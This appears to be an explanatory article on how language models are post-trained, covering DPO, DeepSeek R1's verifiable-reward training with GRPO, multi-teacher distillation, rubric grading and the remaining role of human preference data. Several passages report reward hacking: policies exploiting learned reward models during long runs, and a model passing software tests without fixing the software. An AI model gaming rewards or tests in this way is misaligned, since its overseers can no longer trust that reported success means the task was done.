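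DPO also did well in its first tests. Rafailov and colleagues reused the comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had collected in 2020. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The largest models in these tests had 6 billion parameters, so the results showed that DPO was good value for small laboratories, but not how well it would work at the scale of ChatGPT.

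The drawback is that a policy trained on a fixed file never gets feedback on its own latest answers. Such feedback had protected the 2017 agents from exploiting their reward models. Developers can recover some of this protection by repeating the process with new answers. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as many such rounds, which use DPO, PPO or simple selection of the best answers.

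The DPO formula doesn't require a person to choose the better answer. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia used DPO on answers to visual questions, sorted by whether they were correct.

### Answers that a program can check

Correct answers became the main source of reward for a new kind of model. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which reasons at length before it answers. A chart from OpenAI's announcement, reproduced by Lambert, shows that o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose with the amount of computing used in training and in producing each answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for R1, a model of the same kind.

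The general method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first tried it on a base model without supervised fine-tuning, and called the result R1-Zero. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. A program compared the answer with a known solution, or ran the model's code against tests, and gave 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A second reward covered the format, but nobody graded the reasoning.

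DeepSeek replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value network. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer counts as good or bad relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more probable, while each wrong answer gets −0.58 and becomes less probable. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

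R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human competitors. It also began to check its work and try other approaches, although no one had shown it how.

Guo and colleagues deliberately kept learned reward models out of this training. They had found that policies exploit such models in long runs, and R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. They had also found that retraining the reward models is expensive. A program that checks a numerical answer against the correct one has far fewer errors to exploit, but someone has to know the correct answer first. The researchers left out mathematical proofs, for instance, because it was hard to tell whether they were correct.

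Other researchers quickly took up the approach. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one said R1 had been "quite influential". In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, an expert attributed part of the appeal to the fact that reading preferences are subjective, whereas a program can verify answers to math and coding problems.

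### Where people enter R1's training

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of reasoning. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained R1 in four further stages. The table gives R1's scores after each stage on the AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model estimates which answers people would prefer.

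| Stage | Source of training signal | Role of people | AIME | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Programs that check answers | None directly | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | Several thousand readable examples of reasoning | Rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning and checked a model's rewrites | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Programs, plus a reward for staying in one language | None directly | 74.0 | 55.8 |
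| 3. Supervised fine-tuning | Selected answers from the model, plus writing and other general tasks | Helped create examples for tasks without a checker | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| 4. Reinforcement learning | Programs, plus reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness | Wrote the safety guidelines | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The motive for the first stage was "primarily product-driven". Users found reasoning more engaging when it read like a person thinking aloud, so annotators rewrote it in a conversational style. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this style could lead users to trust the model more than they should. The reward for staying in one language was also for readers' benefit, though it slightly lowered the model's performance.

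The last stage looks most like RLHF, but DeepSeek had its earlier model V3, rather than people, compare answers for helpfulness. V3 judged each pair four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek used the resulting reward model in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led the policy to exploit it.

This stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points and the AIME score by less than 2. So a short period of training that included preferences coincided with a large gain in a judge's ratings of the answers, but the judge was another language model. The score on Arena-Hard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek had given V3 that test's own judging instructions for labeling the training pairs, so the model was trained on preferences based on the test's criteria.

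### The compute spent on reinforcement learning

InstructGPT used 1.6% as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For R1 the figure was still only about 5%, according to Lambert (2026) in the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. Beam, which Reflection AI announced in October 2026, used more than 1.7 times as many processor-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, used about four times as many, though Lambert had to estimate the number of processors used in pretraining.

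Lambert also reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pretraining fell from 67% of their computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. The later figures are estimates.

Very little of this growth comes from human feedback. The largest runs train models as agents in about a million simulated tasks, many of them in programming or web research. Comparing processor-hours overstates reinforcement learning's lead over pretraining, because reinforcement learning spends much of its processor time generating attempts, which uses the processors less intensively than pretraining does.

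Processor-hours also don't measure how much each kind of training affects a user. Lambert cites one day of a training run at Microsoft AI in which a typical attempt at a software engineering task lasted 93 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for an instruction-following task. Training on human preferences could have a large effect on how a model talks and still use very few of the processor-hours.

### Specialists merged into one model

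When developers train one model on everything at once, improving one skill can damage another. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, introduced a solution that others soon adopted. Developers first train separate copies of a model as specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding or safety. They then train a single student model to combine what the specialists have learned, a process called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

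The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject calculates how probable it would have made each token. The signal for a token is

ln(specialist's probability / student's probability)

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is +1.1 and the student becomes more likely to produce that token. If the specialist gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the signal is −1.4 and the student becomes less likely to produce it. Distillation gives a separate signal for every token, whereas RLHF gives one score to a whole answer.

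DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), as did Nvidia for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve. Lambert reports that OpenAI's latest GPT models also use the technique. *MOPD* (2026) found that the merged model matched or beat the relevant specialist on most benchmarks. But the specialists need to share an origin with the student. When the researchers substituted a larger, stronger mathematics teacher with a different origin, training became unstable and, in one version, collapsed.

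After the merger, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash scored about five points higher on the 2025 AIME and four points higher on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, but four points lower on that benchmark's creative writing prompts. No specialist was better on the creative writing prompts than the student had been before the merger.

Under this arrangement, one specialist teacher can handle human preferences. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes an "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. It supplied the signal for 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second round, which was meant to improve chat and vision. The other teachers covered agent tasks, reasoning, and images or video.

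### Grading by written rubrics

Many requests have no answer that a program can check, but developers can still describe much of what a good response would contain. They write these criteria into a rubric, and a language model grades responses against it. The criteria for a condolence letter might be that it mentions the person who died, avoids giving advice and stays under a page. Xiaomi used rubrics and reference answers in this way to reward helpfulness and safety.

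DeepSeek went further with its V4 models and abandoned reward models that learn from large numbers of human labels and output a single number. It instead uses a generative reward model, which reasons in words about an answer before grading it. The policy itself acts as the reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to answer and to grade at the same time. The company reports "highly robust scoring" from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". One reason for doubt is that a model grading its own answers may overlook the mistakes it made in writing them.

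A generative reward model can also learn from human comparisons. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained one to reproduce the choices in HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences, and in votes from LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Nvidia chose this design over a Bradley-Terry reward model because other researchers had found that generative reward models work better on unfamiliar answers and are harder to exploit.

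### What people still judge

The best evidence on current practice comes from companies that release their models' weights, especially Nvidia and several Chinese developers. This evidence may not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose products have far more users.

Among open developers, human comparisons matter most for the general quality of conversation. Nvidia trained *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) in a separate RLHF stage on human preference data, with an added reward for brevity. For Nemotron 3.5, Nvidia trained the alignment teacher on preference data and examples about the model's identity and abilities, so some of the model's character comes from the same stage.

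Open-ended writing also still depends on people. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) had a language model explain which of two stories was better, and kept an explanation only if its verdict agreed with human annotators and stayed the same when the order of the stories was reversed. It then used these explanations to train a reward model for fiction. The Chinese developer of *GLM-5* (2026) returned to demonstrations, with experts writing answers to guide the model's style. It had noticed that models trained only on other models' text drift towards a recognizable style, "often verbose, formulaic, or lacking the nuance of skilled human writing". This observation is a reason to doubt that AI judges can replace people in matters of taste, though it did not come from a controlled test.

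Written policies have largely replaced human preferences in teaching models when to refuse. Nvidia generated the safety examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra with models that followed a policy for each type of prompt, and Xiaomi graded safety with a rubric. DeepSeek labeled R1's safety data as safe or unsafe under guidelines, without asking people which of two replies they preferred. Companies have good reason to prefer written policies, because refusals have to satisfy lawyers and regulators and be consistent from one user to the next, which the separate choices of many labelers do not guarantee.

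### Preference training as a commercial advantage

In 2022 few companies could train a model on human preferences. By 2026 the algorithms were public, DPO had made the training cheap, and anyone could download large collections of human choices. DeepSeek had shown with R1 that a company could get high scores for helpfulness by training on an AI judge's comparisons. The method therefore no longer sets a company's models apart, and the leading laboratories put most of their additional computing into agents, coding and reasoning.

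A company's preference data may still give it an advantage. Nvidia probably would not have collected new preferences if the public ones were just as good, and OpenAI can learn from the feedback of hundreds of millions of users, which no competitor has. But the GPT-4o update showed that a company can have users' ratings and still use them badly. Preference training now looks more like a requirement for a pleasant chatbot than a reason to choose one over another. This is less certain for closed models, whose private data could matter more than outsiders can tell.

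### Goals that nobody can write down

Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach goals for which nobody could write a reward function. Verifiable rewards do not serve that aim, because they work only where somebody can write one. They also bring back the old danger that a model will earn the reward without doing the task. A model that has to pass software tests may find a way to pass them without fixing the software, just as the boat in CoastRunners scored points without racing.

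Principles and rubrics let developers state many everyday goals in ordinary language, which has replaced much of the work once done through human comparisons. In 2017 a programmer could not turn "be polite" into a formula that a computer could evaluate, but a language model can now read that instruction and judge a reply by it reasonably well.

But the instruction only works if the model interprets it as people do, and human comparisons are still the most direct way to check. Researchers who trained a model to judge fiction did not trust its explanations until its verdicts matched those of human readers. Similarly, a rubric can specify an elegant backflip, but someone still has to watch pairs of clips to check whether the model judges elegance as people do.
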